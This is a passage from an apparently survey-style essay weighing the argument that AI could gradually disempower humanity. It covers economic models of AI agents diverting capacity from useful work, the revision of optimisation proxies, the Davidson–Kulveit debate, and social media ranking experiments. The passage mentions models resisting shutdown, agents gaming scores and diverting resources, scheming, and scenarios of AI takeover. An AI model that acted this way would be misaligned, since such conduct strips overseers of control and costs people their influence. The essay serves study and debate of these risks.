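In the bottom row, one more unit of useful work is five times as profitable as in the top row, so prices strongly reward good behaviour. This incentive makes no difference because hardly any of the profit is likely to survive. The middle equilibrium is unstable. If agents expected slightly more or less diversion than 35%, their choices would move the economy towards one of the two stable equilibria. A single firm could not lead the economy out of the bad equilibrium, because its effect on the shared risk is negligible.

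These figures are extreme. The disaster destroys 99% of output, and even the good equilibrium carries a 14% chance of it. Pinter proves that only one equilibrium exists if the risk rises slowly enough with diversion or a disaster destroys little enough output. The result is a warning about what markets could fail to prevent, but it doesn't show that real economies are near that point.

### Whether markets build too much AI

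Owners also decide how much AI capacity to install. An owner in the model accounts for what the firm's own agent diverts but takes wages and the shared risk as given. When all firms expand together, they bid up wages, which weakens the restraint on every agent, and the extra diversion makes a disaster more likely. Pinter proves that firms in a single-industry economy install too much AI if agents divert anything and the feedback through risk is not too strong. A small coordinated cut would leave people better off. In one illustration, the best amount is about 14% below the market level.

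With two industries, the result can reverse. In a numerical example, AI agents in software divert 61% of their capacity from useful work, while those in device-making divert only 0.25%. More AI in device-making means more devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. This makes useful work more rewarding for the software agents, so they divert less. That improvement outweighs the extra diversion in device-making, which means the market puts too little AI into making devices. A small tax on AI capacity therefore helps people if it falls on software but hurts them if it falls on devices.

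The one-industry result is a theorem with conditions, whereas the two-industry result is a fairly robust example. When Pinter tried 27 combinations of how much the agents value their scores, expanding the second industry still helped people in 25 of them. But the reversal disappears if buyers can easily replace one product with the other. A regulator who wanted to use these results would need to know a lot about each industry.

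Pinter also considers what happens as AI takes over more tasks. In an illustration with AI capacity held fixed, the share of tasks that need people falls from 65% to 55%. Diversion drops from 11.4% of capacity to 6.6%, because useful AI work becomes more rewarding. Output rises by 5%, but wages fall by 11%, so workers lose some of the income that gave them influence. Market discipline can therefore make AI behave better for its owners without addressing the worry about institutions that stop needing people.

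Nobody has measured most of the quantities in this model. To get a sense of their scale, Pinter asked four language models, three times each, to estimate the main ones for an imagined 10,000 software firms over a year. Their central estimates implied that agents would divert 1% to 6.6% of capacity, that the chance of a common loss would be 0.1% to 1.3%, and that there would be a single equilibrium.

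These numbers are very weak evidence. They come from language models' guesses about an imaginary economy, and the low rate of diversion is, in Pinter's words, "largely an input". The same models also generated 36 scenarios, two of which implied chances of loss of about 68% and 83%. One combination of values, all within the ranges given in a single response, produced three equilibria. Data on how much capacity real AI agents divert, and how they respond to rewards and prices, would be much stronger evidence.

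### Harms that have no price

A misbehaving agent in this model costs its owner money, whereas the owner of the ranking system that neglected its users' well-being gained from the neglect. Competition might even favour the platforms that neglected their users most, unless enough of those users left.

Economists' most general argument for markets, the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, already excludes this kind of case. It states that, under certain conditions, a competitive market leads to a *Pareto efficient* outcome, in which no feasible change could make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. If such a change existed, the person who gains would have to receive goods they can't currently afford, or they would have bought them already. Everyone else would have to receive goods worth at least as much as those they have now. The new arrangement would therefore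 cost more in total than the present one. But firms already produce the most valuable output they can at current prices, so the economy couldn't supply it.

This reasoning counts only things that have a price. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, asks what it would take to extend the theorem to an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), in which AI systems act for people and influence their choices. Perrier adds rights that affect people's autonomy to the goods they own, and shows that the old proof still works if several further conditions hold:

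- The market prices each of these rights, or the law assigns or protects it.
- Nobody can manipulate another person's beliefs or preferences without paying for it or answering to some rule.
- Where an AI system acting for someone pursues a different objective from that person's welfare, the cost of the difference enters the person's budget and brings the system's choices back into line.
- Buyers can verify what they are getting and who is liable for it.

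A company could sell a cheap AI service and use it to reshape what its customers want. The market would clear, but the customers might be worse off in a way that no price reflects. Perrier calls this an *autonomy externality*. It is especially awkward for the sceptics because the people harmed may not notice. Customers whose wishes have changed to suit the product may be perfectly satisfied with it and so have no reason to leave.

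Reputation has a similar weakness. If AI makes forged certificates of quality as convincing as real ones, buyers will pay the same for both, and sellers will earn nothing extra for being honest.

If one of the conditions fails, the outcome may still be efficient, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. The guarantee is modest even when it holds. An economy in which a few people own nearly everything can be Pareto efficient, since helping the rest would mean taking something from the owners.

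One of Perrier's results partly supports the sceptics. Suppose an AI system spends a person's budget, and its objective never differs from that person's welfare by more than some fixed amount. Its choices will then leave the person's welfare at most twice that amount below the best the budget allows. A proxy that is roughly right everywhere is therefore fairly safe. The result does not cover the AI system at the railway junction, because that system was right about three states but completely wrong about the crash.

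### Changing the proxy

Where prices don't correct a bad objective, people can still change it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model so that a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and decides whether to keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off.

Letting the designer intervene hardly helps without further assumptions. A system could sacrifice an enormous amount of something unmeasured for a tiny gain in its score before anyone had time to react, so the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is *efficient*, meaning that it takes from omitted features only what it needs to raise the counted ones. The designer can then build the proxy from the features with the highest sensitivity, those where extra resources would currently add most to welfare. Near the starting point, any increase in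 this proxy also increases welfare. The designer has to step in before the system moves too far from that point, so the system must not change the world faster than people can respond.

Their strongest result holds only if the system leaves everything outside the proxy exactly as it was. Under that condition, the process converges on the best feasible state if each new proxy consists of the features that are most and least sensitive at the time. The ranking platform that started at (3, 3, 6, 6) reaches that state in four steps.

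| Features in the proxy | State (revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| None (start) | (3, 3, 6, 6) | 18 |
| Revenue and well-being | (5.2, 3, 6, 5.2) | 19.5 |
| Engagement and diversity | (5.2, 4.7, 4.7, 5.2) | 19.97 |
| Revenue and engagement | (5, 5, 4.7, 5.2) | 19.99 |
| Diversity and well-being | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

Each proxy in the table counts at most two features, and the platform still reaches the best possible state. But two of the proxies include well-being, which the designer originally left out because it was so hard to measure. Neth objects that the method assumes measurements that would have made a proxy unnecessary if they had been available. The designer must be able to measure every feature at some stage and know how much each one contributes to welfare. Holding the other features constant is just as difficult if nobody can measure them.

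The objection is convincing against the guarantee but less convincing against the general practice of revising objectives. Neth agrees that changing a proxy can sometimes prevent harm. Designers can also require a system to do well on several proxies at once, which helps unless all the proxies leave out the same thing.

Companies can also keep the same objective and make it harder to game. In Pinter's model, owners can pay for checks such as hidden tests, which reduce the agent's reward for work that only looks good. Extra checking doesn't always leave people better off, because it raises output and wages, and higher wages weaken the restraint on the agents. Moving a little money from AI capacity to checking does help, at least when starting from the split that owners would choose for themselves.

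### Stopping when things get worse

Neth also considers a less demanding rule, called "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can and let the system pursue it. If things start to get worse, they stop and look for a better proxy. They only have to know whether things are improving, without measuring every feature or even saying how good things are. For example, parents can often tell that a school is getting worse without being able to give it a score.

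The rule does not guarantee reaching the best state, and welfare could fall from the first day, but it limits the loss. It can also tolerate some delay. On the ranking platform, a designer who overshot the best state and stopped at (6, 6, 3.7, 3.7) would still have raised welfare from 18 to about 19.5.

Even so, people may not know whether things are getting better or worse. A platform's revenue figures arrive every day, but damage to its users' trust might take years to show, and by then the company could blame something else. People may also have legal or institutional reasons to keep a failing target. The AI system also has to allow people to switch it off. Neth notes some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. Neth thinks shutdown resistance is probably easier to solve than finding the perfect proxy for every situation.

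All of these defences need somebody who notices the harm and has both the power and a reason to act, but on a large platform these may be different people. Users are the first to notice that they feel worse, but they can't change the ranking. Engineers can change it, but they mostly see the score. Executives can overrule the engineers, but they would have to accept lower revenue, perhaps while a rival kept its old system and took their advertisers. Correction then depends on something that informs the people with power or gives them a reason to act, such as users who can easily leave, a court that makes the company pay for the harm, or a regulator that can inspect the company's data and order a change.

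## The case that aligned AI and human ownership keep people in charge

Unlike the users of a ranking system, the owner of an AI company can change the company's AI, and would have strong reason to do so if it were about to leave the owner powerless. Some sceptics therefore doubt that humanity as a whole will lose control to AI. They expect many people to lose influence but think other people will gain it, if AI systems do what their owners intend and tell them the truth.

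The researcher Tom Davidson makes this case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that the most convincing versions of their story either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power.

### Who owns the machines

Workers in the United States have received about 60% of national income for over a century. If AI took over all their work and output rose tenfold, wages would disappear, but Davidson points out that the income would still go to somebody. If nobody paid the AI systems, all of it would go to the owners of the machines, who are people. Humanity would then receive all of a much larger income, though most individuals might receive none of it.

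In the earlier example, households' share of purchases fell from 70% to 7%, and the other 93% was trade among mines, chip makers and data centres. If people own those companies and can make them pay out, they have chosen to reinvest and could spend the money instead. Competition may force owners to let AI run their businesses without supervision, but not to give up ownership.

Employers might one day pay AI systems wages. Davidson expects these wages to stay low, because companies can always build more computers and run more copies. An AI system would then spend nearly all its earnings on the computing power it runs on and have little left to save. If its wages stayed high, governments could tax more than half of them and give the money to people.

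A commenter on the post objected that competition also pushes companies' revenue down towards their costs, yet some companies earn more than they spend, reinvest the surplus and gain lasting advantages. Davidson agreed that AI wages wouldn't be exactly at the limit, but still expected them to be close. Davidson was more impressed by the suggestion that AI systems could blur the line between investment and their own consumption. For example, an AI-run firm might buy chips for its own purposes and record them as a business expense, avoiding both tax and the need for a wage. But an aligned system wouldn't do this against its owner's wishes, so the example supports Davidson's view that the danger depends on misalignment.

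### Whether people could keep their share

Kulveit's reply to the post questions whether people could hold on to what they own. The easiest way for a saver to keep pace with an economy is an index fund, which buys a small piece of every company in a large group. This works less well when the economy is changing radically, because much of the growth may happen in companies outside the fund. Another commenter, replying on Kulveit's behalf, noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advisers. (Anthropic has since gone public, in November 2026, as Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports.)

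Davidson replied to Kulveit that people could have AI invest for them, much as venture capitalists invest for people today. A third commenter pointed out that rules which shut out ordinary savers would shut out AI systems at least as much. Kulveit's defender conceded this but thought that the few AI systems inside a successful company could expand very quickly. Nobody explained why they would expand faster than people in the same company who had AI to help them. On this narrow question Davidson's side has the stronger argument, because such rules mostly shift wealth from some people to others, though this still hurts those who lose out.

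Kulveit's side did better on property rights. People in rich countries tend to think of these rights as secure, but they last only as long as the state enforces them. Davidson asked why this would matter more in future, given that property already depends completely on the state. Kulveit's defender replied that someone who loses their savings today can still work, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. In a fully automated economy, everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

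Davidson suggests that the state could give everyone capital, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. A grant of $400,000 that earned 5% would pay $20,000 a year. The government would have less leverage over citizens than it would with a monthly payment, because they would not need it to approve new payments each year. But a parliament that no longer needed its citizens could still repeal the law or tax the returns.

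### Whose instructions the AI follows

Davidson finds it hard to see how the people at the top could lose power. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and Davidson puts the number of people who control them in the dozens. If their AI is aligned, each of them can ask it whether they are heading for disaster and get a truthful answer. They also deal with one another repeatedly, so anyone who breaks an agreement can expect the others to retaliate later, which makes agreements easier to keep.

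Kulveit thinks this argument misdescribes power. The person nominally in charge of a state or large company often serves it more than they control it, and an institution's AI will serve the institution's interests. If a government's AI systems are aligned to the state in general, officials may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If they are aligned to the president personally, a republic becomes a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist. Kulveit's example of empty authority is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax office. Kings once had considerable say over customs duties and could spend the proceeds, but today the office only uses the King's name.

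A commenter objected that English kings didn't lose power quietly and gradually. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed after defying Parliament, and later kings gave up their remaining power partly because they had seen what happened to others. On this reading, the closest parallel is a violent AI takeover in some countries followed by surrender in the rest. The objection weakens the monarchy as an example of unnoticed decline, but the example still shows that rulers can keep their titles after losing the power that went with them.

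The same commenter noted that some aristocrats were also persuaded by the best writers of the day, who often argued for giving power to the people. AI systems that write most of what people read might likewise persuade them to give up power. Davidson answers that people with money will decide which culture sells, and that those who fall for harmful ideas will visibly do worse, so others won't copy them. Kulveit replies that culture shapes what people want to buy, and cites as evidence anonymous social media accounts run by people in India and Pakistan, who have almost no economic power but influence American political debate and some of its richest participants.

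Davidson thinks the comparison fails because people will own the AI systems that produce culture. They will, but people also own the companies that produce clickbait. At the end of the exchange over institutions, Davidson asked why a government's leaders wouldn't notice and change its AI's goals if the AI began to serve the state at their expense. Kulveit left the question open.

### Advice that nobody acts on

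One possible answer is that leaders would ignore a warning. In the online discussion of the original paper, a commenter gave the example of Hugo Chávez, the former president of Venezuela, who could have asked the world's best economists about price controls. They would have advised against the policy, but he either didn't ask or didn't listen. People who dislike what an honest AI says can also switch to one that flatters them.

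In other cases, the advice may be impossible to follow. One defender of the paper imagines an AI system that tells its user that people are losing control and that only a massive reform of government would stop this. The system refuses to explain how to achieve the reform, because the government's own AI systems are watching and the explanation would get both it and the user into trouble.

Another defender describes two human-led teams of people and AI. The first team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The second gives the same instruction but adds that people must stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, it will probably be the first, with its people no longer in control, even though both AI systems did exactly what their users asked.

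A critic asked why only one of the two teams should survive. Suppose human supervision cuts a company's growth from 10% to 8% a year. Compared with an unsupervised rival of the same initial size, it will be 83% as large after ten years and only 40% as large after fifty. If the law protects the supervised company's property, its owners will be very rich even as their share of the economy shrinks. If the rival can seize that property, they may lose everything. The story of the two teams is therefore more convincing for armies than for companies in a country with working courts.

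When one of the paper's defenders pointed out that political leaders regularly choose bad advisers, Davidson conceded that AI advisers might fail to warn people adequately about a future much worse than it could have been. Davidson still thought they would give enough warning if everyone was about to die.

### Three properties that would block complete disempowerment

Another critic who commented on the original paper named three properties of the present world that would make it hard for everyone to lose power, if they last:

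1. AI systems are aligned well enough that their makers can easily prevent outrageous lying and tampering with measurements if they want to.
2. No powerful society gives highly productive AI systems strong rights, especially property rights, before it is fairly confident that they share human values.
3. No conflict becomes so bitter that people think it worth a serious risk of destroying humanity.

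With these three properties in place, owners would know what their AI was doing and could redirect it, and politicians could change any system with obviously terrible results. If people were starving while the government built gold statues in honour of AI, a candidate could win an election by promising to stop this. The critic was not especially confident in the first property and put the chance that AI capable of replacing people would scheme against them at perhaps 20%. The critic also agreed that a society that lost any of the three would struggle to get it back.

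One of the paper's co-authors accepted most of the first and third properties but replied that the argument doesn't depend on either being false. Companies do a lot of harm without lying, by pursuing profit ruthlessly or by choosing true but misleading facts. The prospect of a war can push states to hand decisions to AI even if the war never comes. The co-author expected the second property to fail first. AI systems might legally own nothing but control a great many assets in practice, because competition rewards firms that let AI decide and people find it hard to check the results.

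The co-author added that many chief executives already don't understand most of what their companies do. The critic agreed, but observed that shareholders still get the profits. Davidson describes the same gap between deciding and owning, which the two sides left unresolved. The critic finished by asking for a concrete story in which every step is plausible and power ends up with AI systems, not with shareholders or dictators.

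### The most plausible story Davidson could construct

Davidson tried to write such a story in support of the paper. It has about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of firms that build products on top of AI. The AI systems don't seek power, but they are somewhat misaligned. To keep up with others, people have to use systems that do a little of what their users want and divert over 99% of the resources to their own goals.

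People then adopt beliefs that make this seem reasonable, for instance that an AI system's wishes deserve respect or that nobody should worry about what happens in twenty years. They prefer AI that plays down the risk, and companies stop selling AI that warns them, since the warnings make the companies look bad. Hundreds of executives and officials would have to agree to stop, but they have little selfish reason to, because their own lives aren't in danger. Countries also can't verify each other's promises. An AI inspector would have to examine another country's code and training data, and that country would suspect it of passing secrets home.

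Davidson found this coherent and more convincing than expected, but still unlikely, partly because it requires AI systems to stay somewhat misaligned for years. During that time, people could set millions of them to work on alignment at more than a hundred times human speed. Decently aligned systems would make progress, and each improvement would help with the next. If the systems sabotaged the work instead, that would be the familiar scenario of power-seeking AI.

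Davidson guesses that everybody losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Some of the disagreement over this guess was about what "aligned" means. Kulveit agrees that the threat depends on misalignment if "aligned" means carrying out what humanity would want after careful reflection, but not if it means doing what the developer wants and handling conflicts tolerably well. Davidson thinks the threat depends on misalignment even under the weaker definition, so they still disagree about whether AI systems that obey their developers would be enough to keep people in charge.

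Davidson also thinks that most work on the problem can wait. A coup or an AI takeover might be over before anyone could respond, but people would see a gradual loss of influence as it happened. By then they would also understand the problem better and have powerful AI to help. A co-author replied that the process has already begun, with companies and countries racing to build AI. Waiting also leaves workers with less leverage, because strikes lose their force as AI takes over the work.

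### Whether the gradual story leaves out resistance

Both sides of this exchange focus on leaders and owners and say little about everyone else. Jedlička argues that forecasts of gradual disempowerment leave out several causal steps through which the public could change the outcome. The table compares these steps with what Kulveit and colleagues include.

| Causal step | How it could change the outcome | What the original paper includes |
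|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | People act on what they believe about AI, much as a false rumour can ruin a sound bank | People can steer culture deliberately, but the paper says little about how beliefs about AI could change its course |
| Organised opposition | People who lose work form movements, and people who depend on the AI industry form rival ones | Strikes, protests and revolution, mainly as checks that AI weakens |
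| Early choices that persist | Standards and laws limit later options, as the choice of railway gauge did | Some pressures that build on themselves, but not how a different early choice might lead elsewhere |
| Differences between countries | The United States, China and the European Union adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules | Competition that pushes all states in the same direction |
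| Attachment and defiance | Some people bond with AI, while others rebel when it seems to limit their freedom | AI friends and romantic partners, but not the rebellion |

The original paper therefore contains part of most of these steps, usually the part that makes matters worse. But Kulveit and colleagues also discuss how states, markets and culture might keep one another in check, and they note that societies gradually learn to resist harmful ideas. They argue that AI could overwhelm both protections, but Jedlička still goes too far in claiming that the paper contains only feedback that reinforces the risk.

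Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it had any effect. The more serious gap is that this doesn't explain why people would stay quiet in the years before the state had such AI. Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

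But resistance doesn't guarantee a better ending. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. Jedlička also doesn't specify when any of these steps would be decisive, and accepts that events might follow the gradual story for a long time before unrest interrupted them. The critique therefore makes the future harder to predict, but not clearly safer. It also casts some doubt on Davidson's expectation that leaders will cooperate fairly easily, because careful agreements are hard to reach in a society in the middle of a bitter conflict over AI.

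### Whether handing decisions to AI would be bad

Davidson questions the assumption, mostly shared by both sides so far, that a loss of human control is something to avoid. Refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be "a grave mistake", because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and such an AI might be better in all these respects. Adults don't let a ten-year-old make big decisions, and people might be in the child's position relative to the AI. If AI can carry out people's wishes better than they can themselves, letting it decide could even increase their effective control.

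One could go further and accept a peaceful loss of relative power even to AI systems with aims of their own. Most citizens of a small country have almost no influence over the world economy, and many of them live very well. If people kept their homes, health and freedom while AI systems ran an economy a thousand times larger, it isn't obvious that they would have a complaint. Kulveit and colleagues test this view by comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whom now have more ways to make and share traditional art than ever, yet whose cultures are marginal in the states where they live. These peoples also lost power through violence, whereas the view described here accepts only a peaceful loss.

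One argument for self-government is that even a comfortable population needs a way to defend its comforts, because people must be able to take decisions back if the AI turns out to be less aligned than it seemed. Davidson partly accepts this and would want strong evidence of deep alignment before handing decisions over. The argument counts against handing over decisions permanently, but much less against letting AI make decisions that people can reverse.

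Another argument is that people are entitled to govern themselves even if they do it badly. Few citizens of a democracy would accept a dictator merely because the dictator ran the railways better. On this view, Davidson's comparison with a child fails because children eventually take over their own affairs, and people who permanently handed authority to AI would not. This disagreement is about what people value, so better evidence about how well AI performs can't settle it.

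AI companies began to quarrel publicly over this question in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios that some employees at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February 2026 that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, though he had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions.

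Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be comfortable with a "handover" of society to AI. Castro (2026) reports in Newsweek, in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Elon Musk, by contrast, repeated a long-standing prediction that people will become like pet Labradors.

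Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its story. He wrote that AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, agreed with Amodei.

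In public, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta's AI work all oppose letting AI govern, while their companies all sell systems that take over more and more human work. Castro suggests that they may be closer in practice than their rhetoric implies. Most of Amodei's earlier remarks fit his distinction between governing and completing a task. The hardest to fit is his suggestion in a 2024 essay that AI systems might one day distribute resources according to what the systems think makes sense to reward in people. He presented this as one possible future, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply didn't address his earlier remarks.

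The distinction is also hard to maintain as tasks accumulate. Amodei gives writing software as an example of a task, yet he wants people to supervise AI that helps build more powerful AI. An AI system that assesses one benefits claim is completing a task. If AI systems assess every claim, draft the rules and advise the minister on whether to change them, they are close to governing, even if nobody decided that they should.

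## Evidence on whether pursuing a measured goal harms people

People who argue that narrow objectives do harm cite social media feeds more than any other case. Companies began using software to choose what people see years ago, and the results affect billions of people. The software's objective is *engagement*, which covers clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. This objective leaves out what users would say they want to see and how they treat one another afterwards. Feeds also make good evidence because researchers can change them for some people but not others, which nobody can do with a whole economy.

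### What engagement ranking selects

In 2023 Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for at least two minutes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of whether this gave people what they wanted. Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American users that February and collected the ten tweets at the top of each user's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The user then read all of them in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

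Studies usually report these effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much a quantity normally varies. A rise of 0.1 SD moves something from the middle of the range to above about 54% of the others. Users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones (by 0.06 SD), but they rated the political tweets selected by the ranking lower (by 0.18 SD). The ranked tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 SD) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24 SD), and they left readers feeling worse about the other side (by 0.17 SD). Readers felt angrier, though also a little happier.

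Engagement therefore seems to be a tolerable proxy for what people want in general, but a poor one for what they want in politics. This finding is much milder than the theorem on omitted features would suggest, but the theorem describes the end result of optimisation, while Milli and colleagues studied one platform at one point in time.

They also tried a different objective, re-ranking the same tweets by what each user had said they wanted. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. So a feed can come closer to what its users want and still leave out something the rest of society needs. (With only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to promote.)

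Engagement can mislead partly because people engage with things they dislike. Someone may reply to a post because it infuriates them, and X's software has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. They asked users how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to label the values that posts expressed. They then calculated how well the users' ranking of values matched the ranking in the posts, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical).

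Posts from accounts people chose to follow matched their values moderately well (0.30). But the values the feed was more likely to promote from those posts conflicted slightly with the users' own (−0.15). Replies may help explain this. The posts Democrats liked matched their values (0.25), while the posts they replied to conflicted slightly with them (−0.07). For Republicans, the mismatch between feed and values was much smaller, and it disappeared in a repeat of the study.

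Epstein and colleagues didn't change anyone's feed, so they can't show that replies caused the mismatch, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. They also found that users thought the feed matched their values better than it did. This could make the mismatch harder to correct, because people have little reason to complain about a problem they don't notice.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults designed news feeds for imagined people. Their comments suggested that platforms keep using engagement metrics because they suit the business, not because they reflect what users value. Users can't see inside the companies, so this is weak evidence about motives. More encouragingly, Milli and colleagues report that experts from seven large platforms agreed that surveying users about individual posts,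 and using the answers in ranking, can make people more likely to keep coming back.

### What happens when researchers change the feed

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to test whether changing Facebook and Instagram feeds would affect users' political attitudes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Some experiments gave users a chronological feed instead of one ranked for engagement, while others showed them fewer reshared posts or fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. None had a detectable effect on *affective polarisation*, which is dislike of people who support the other party, or on other political attitudes. People who got the chronological feed used the platforms less, so the ranking was raising engagement, but the experiments found no sign that it was quickly harming politics.

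One possible explanation is that these changes were too blunt. A chronological feed removes some hostile posts and adds others. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues targeted hostile posts directly in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). In summer 2024, 1,256 Americans who used X installed a browser extension that could reorder their feed as it loaded. A language model scored each political post for eight warning signs, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other party, and flagged any post with at least four. Before the experiment changed any feeds, flagged posts made up about 11% of what people saw.

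For a week, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed for some users and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their ordinary feeds. Everyone rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. On average, warmth rose by 2.1 degrees with fewer hostile posts and fell by 2.5 with more. Both estimates have wide margins of error, and the rise could plausibly have been anywhere from almost nothing to 4 degrees.

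People who saw fewer hostile posts also felt about 5 points less angry while scrolling, on a 100-point scale, but the difference had gone by the time of a survey after the experiment. Time spent, likes and reposts didn't change measurably.

This experiment shows that hostile content affects people, but it doesn't show that they see it because of engagement ranking. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. Ranking by engagement probably promotes hostile posts because it promotes political posts in general.

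Stray and colleagues then ran a much longer test, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. (Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote the theorem on omitted features, is one of the co-authors.) They compared the platforms' own ranking with five alternatives:

- moving constructive posts up the feed;
- doing the same while moving hostile posts down;
- replacing political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of each party;
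- replacing them with posts that both parties' supporters would probably find valuable;
- adding news from reliable outlets across the political spectrum.

Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees, about as much as it has widened every two and a half years in recent decades. Trust in other people rose slightly. Support for political violence, empathy with opponents and knowledge of the news didn't change significantly. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones, so a platform that made the same changes for everyone might see larger effects.

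The effects on engagement were more surprising. People spent 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. If X's ranking had already maximised the time people spent there, an outsider's browser extension should not have been able to increase it. In the earlier example of the ranking platform, engagement and welfare rose together until the easy gains ran out. X may not have reached that point, which would support the sceptics who think a company can often fix its objective at little cost. Facebook's result fits the more pessimistic view that less harmful feeds cost companies money.

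### Why switching a feed off may not undo its effects

The experiments with Meta could only show what happens when people who already have a ranked feed lose it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested what happens when people gain one. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's ranked or chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. About a quarter had previously been using the chronological feed.

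Among people used to the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 SD and made opinions on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 SD. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people used to the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one had no significant effect on their opinions. Neither switch affected polarisation or well-being.

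Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is that the ranked feed changes whom people follow. It showed users more posts by political activists, and those new to it began following more conservative activists. People who later turn the ranking off still follow the accounts they found through it, so they keep seeing much of the same material. This could explain why the experiments with Meta found no effect. It would also make the change in opinions harder to undo, because people might not return to their earlier views if a company restored the old feed.

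The evidence for this is only suggestive. People who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed may differ from everyone else in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The direction of the shift may reflect the preferences of X's owner, Elon Musk, as well as the pursuit of engagement. And becoming more conservative is not a loss of welfare. The experiment does show that a feed can change people's political opinions when they only wanted something to read.

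### Harm to users and harm to society

Most of these experiments measured politics more closely than well-being, and those that did ask about well-being found little effect. Six months of less divisive feeds didn't improve well-being in Stray and colleagues' experiment, and seven weeks of X's ranked feed didn't reduce it in Gauthier and colleagues'. Piccardi and colleagues did record changes in anger, but they were brief.

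*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) describes an experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Researchers paid some users to turn off personalised recommendations for four weeks and others to stop using the app. People who turned off the recommendations used Douyin less afterwards, reported getting more done at work or in their studies, and liked the app less. This looks like evidence that they had been spending time on the personalised feed that they would rather have spent on something else. However, they knew which change they had made and may have reported the benefit they expected. People who gave up the app entirely ended up with worse mental health, so a product can waste its users' time and still benefit them.

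Some changes that helped society made the platforms less pleasant for users. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, adding reliable news reduced polarisation by 0.044 SD, one of the largest effects of any alternative, but worsened people's reported experience of the platforms by 0.068 SD. Adding posts that challenged political stereotypes had a similar drawback. Bad news is unpleasant, and the new posts may have displaced ones that people enjoyed. By contrast, promoting constructive posts while demoting hostile ones reduced polarisation without a significant decline in users' experience.

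A company that switched its objective from engagement to user satisfaction might therefore reject the news feed, even if the country would benefit from it. The conflict is between users and other people, so measuring users' wishes perfectly wouldn't fix this externality, although a regulator or a public-spirited company could.

The evidence moderately supports the claim that optimising feeds for engagement promotes content people don't want, particularly in politics. It gives much weaker support to the claim that this makes users' lives worse. Some experiments find small effects on polarisation, and others find none.

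### Training language models to win over an audience

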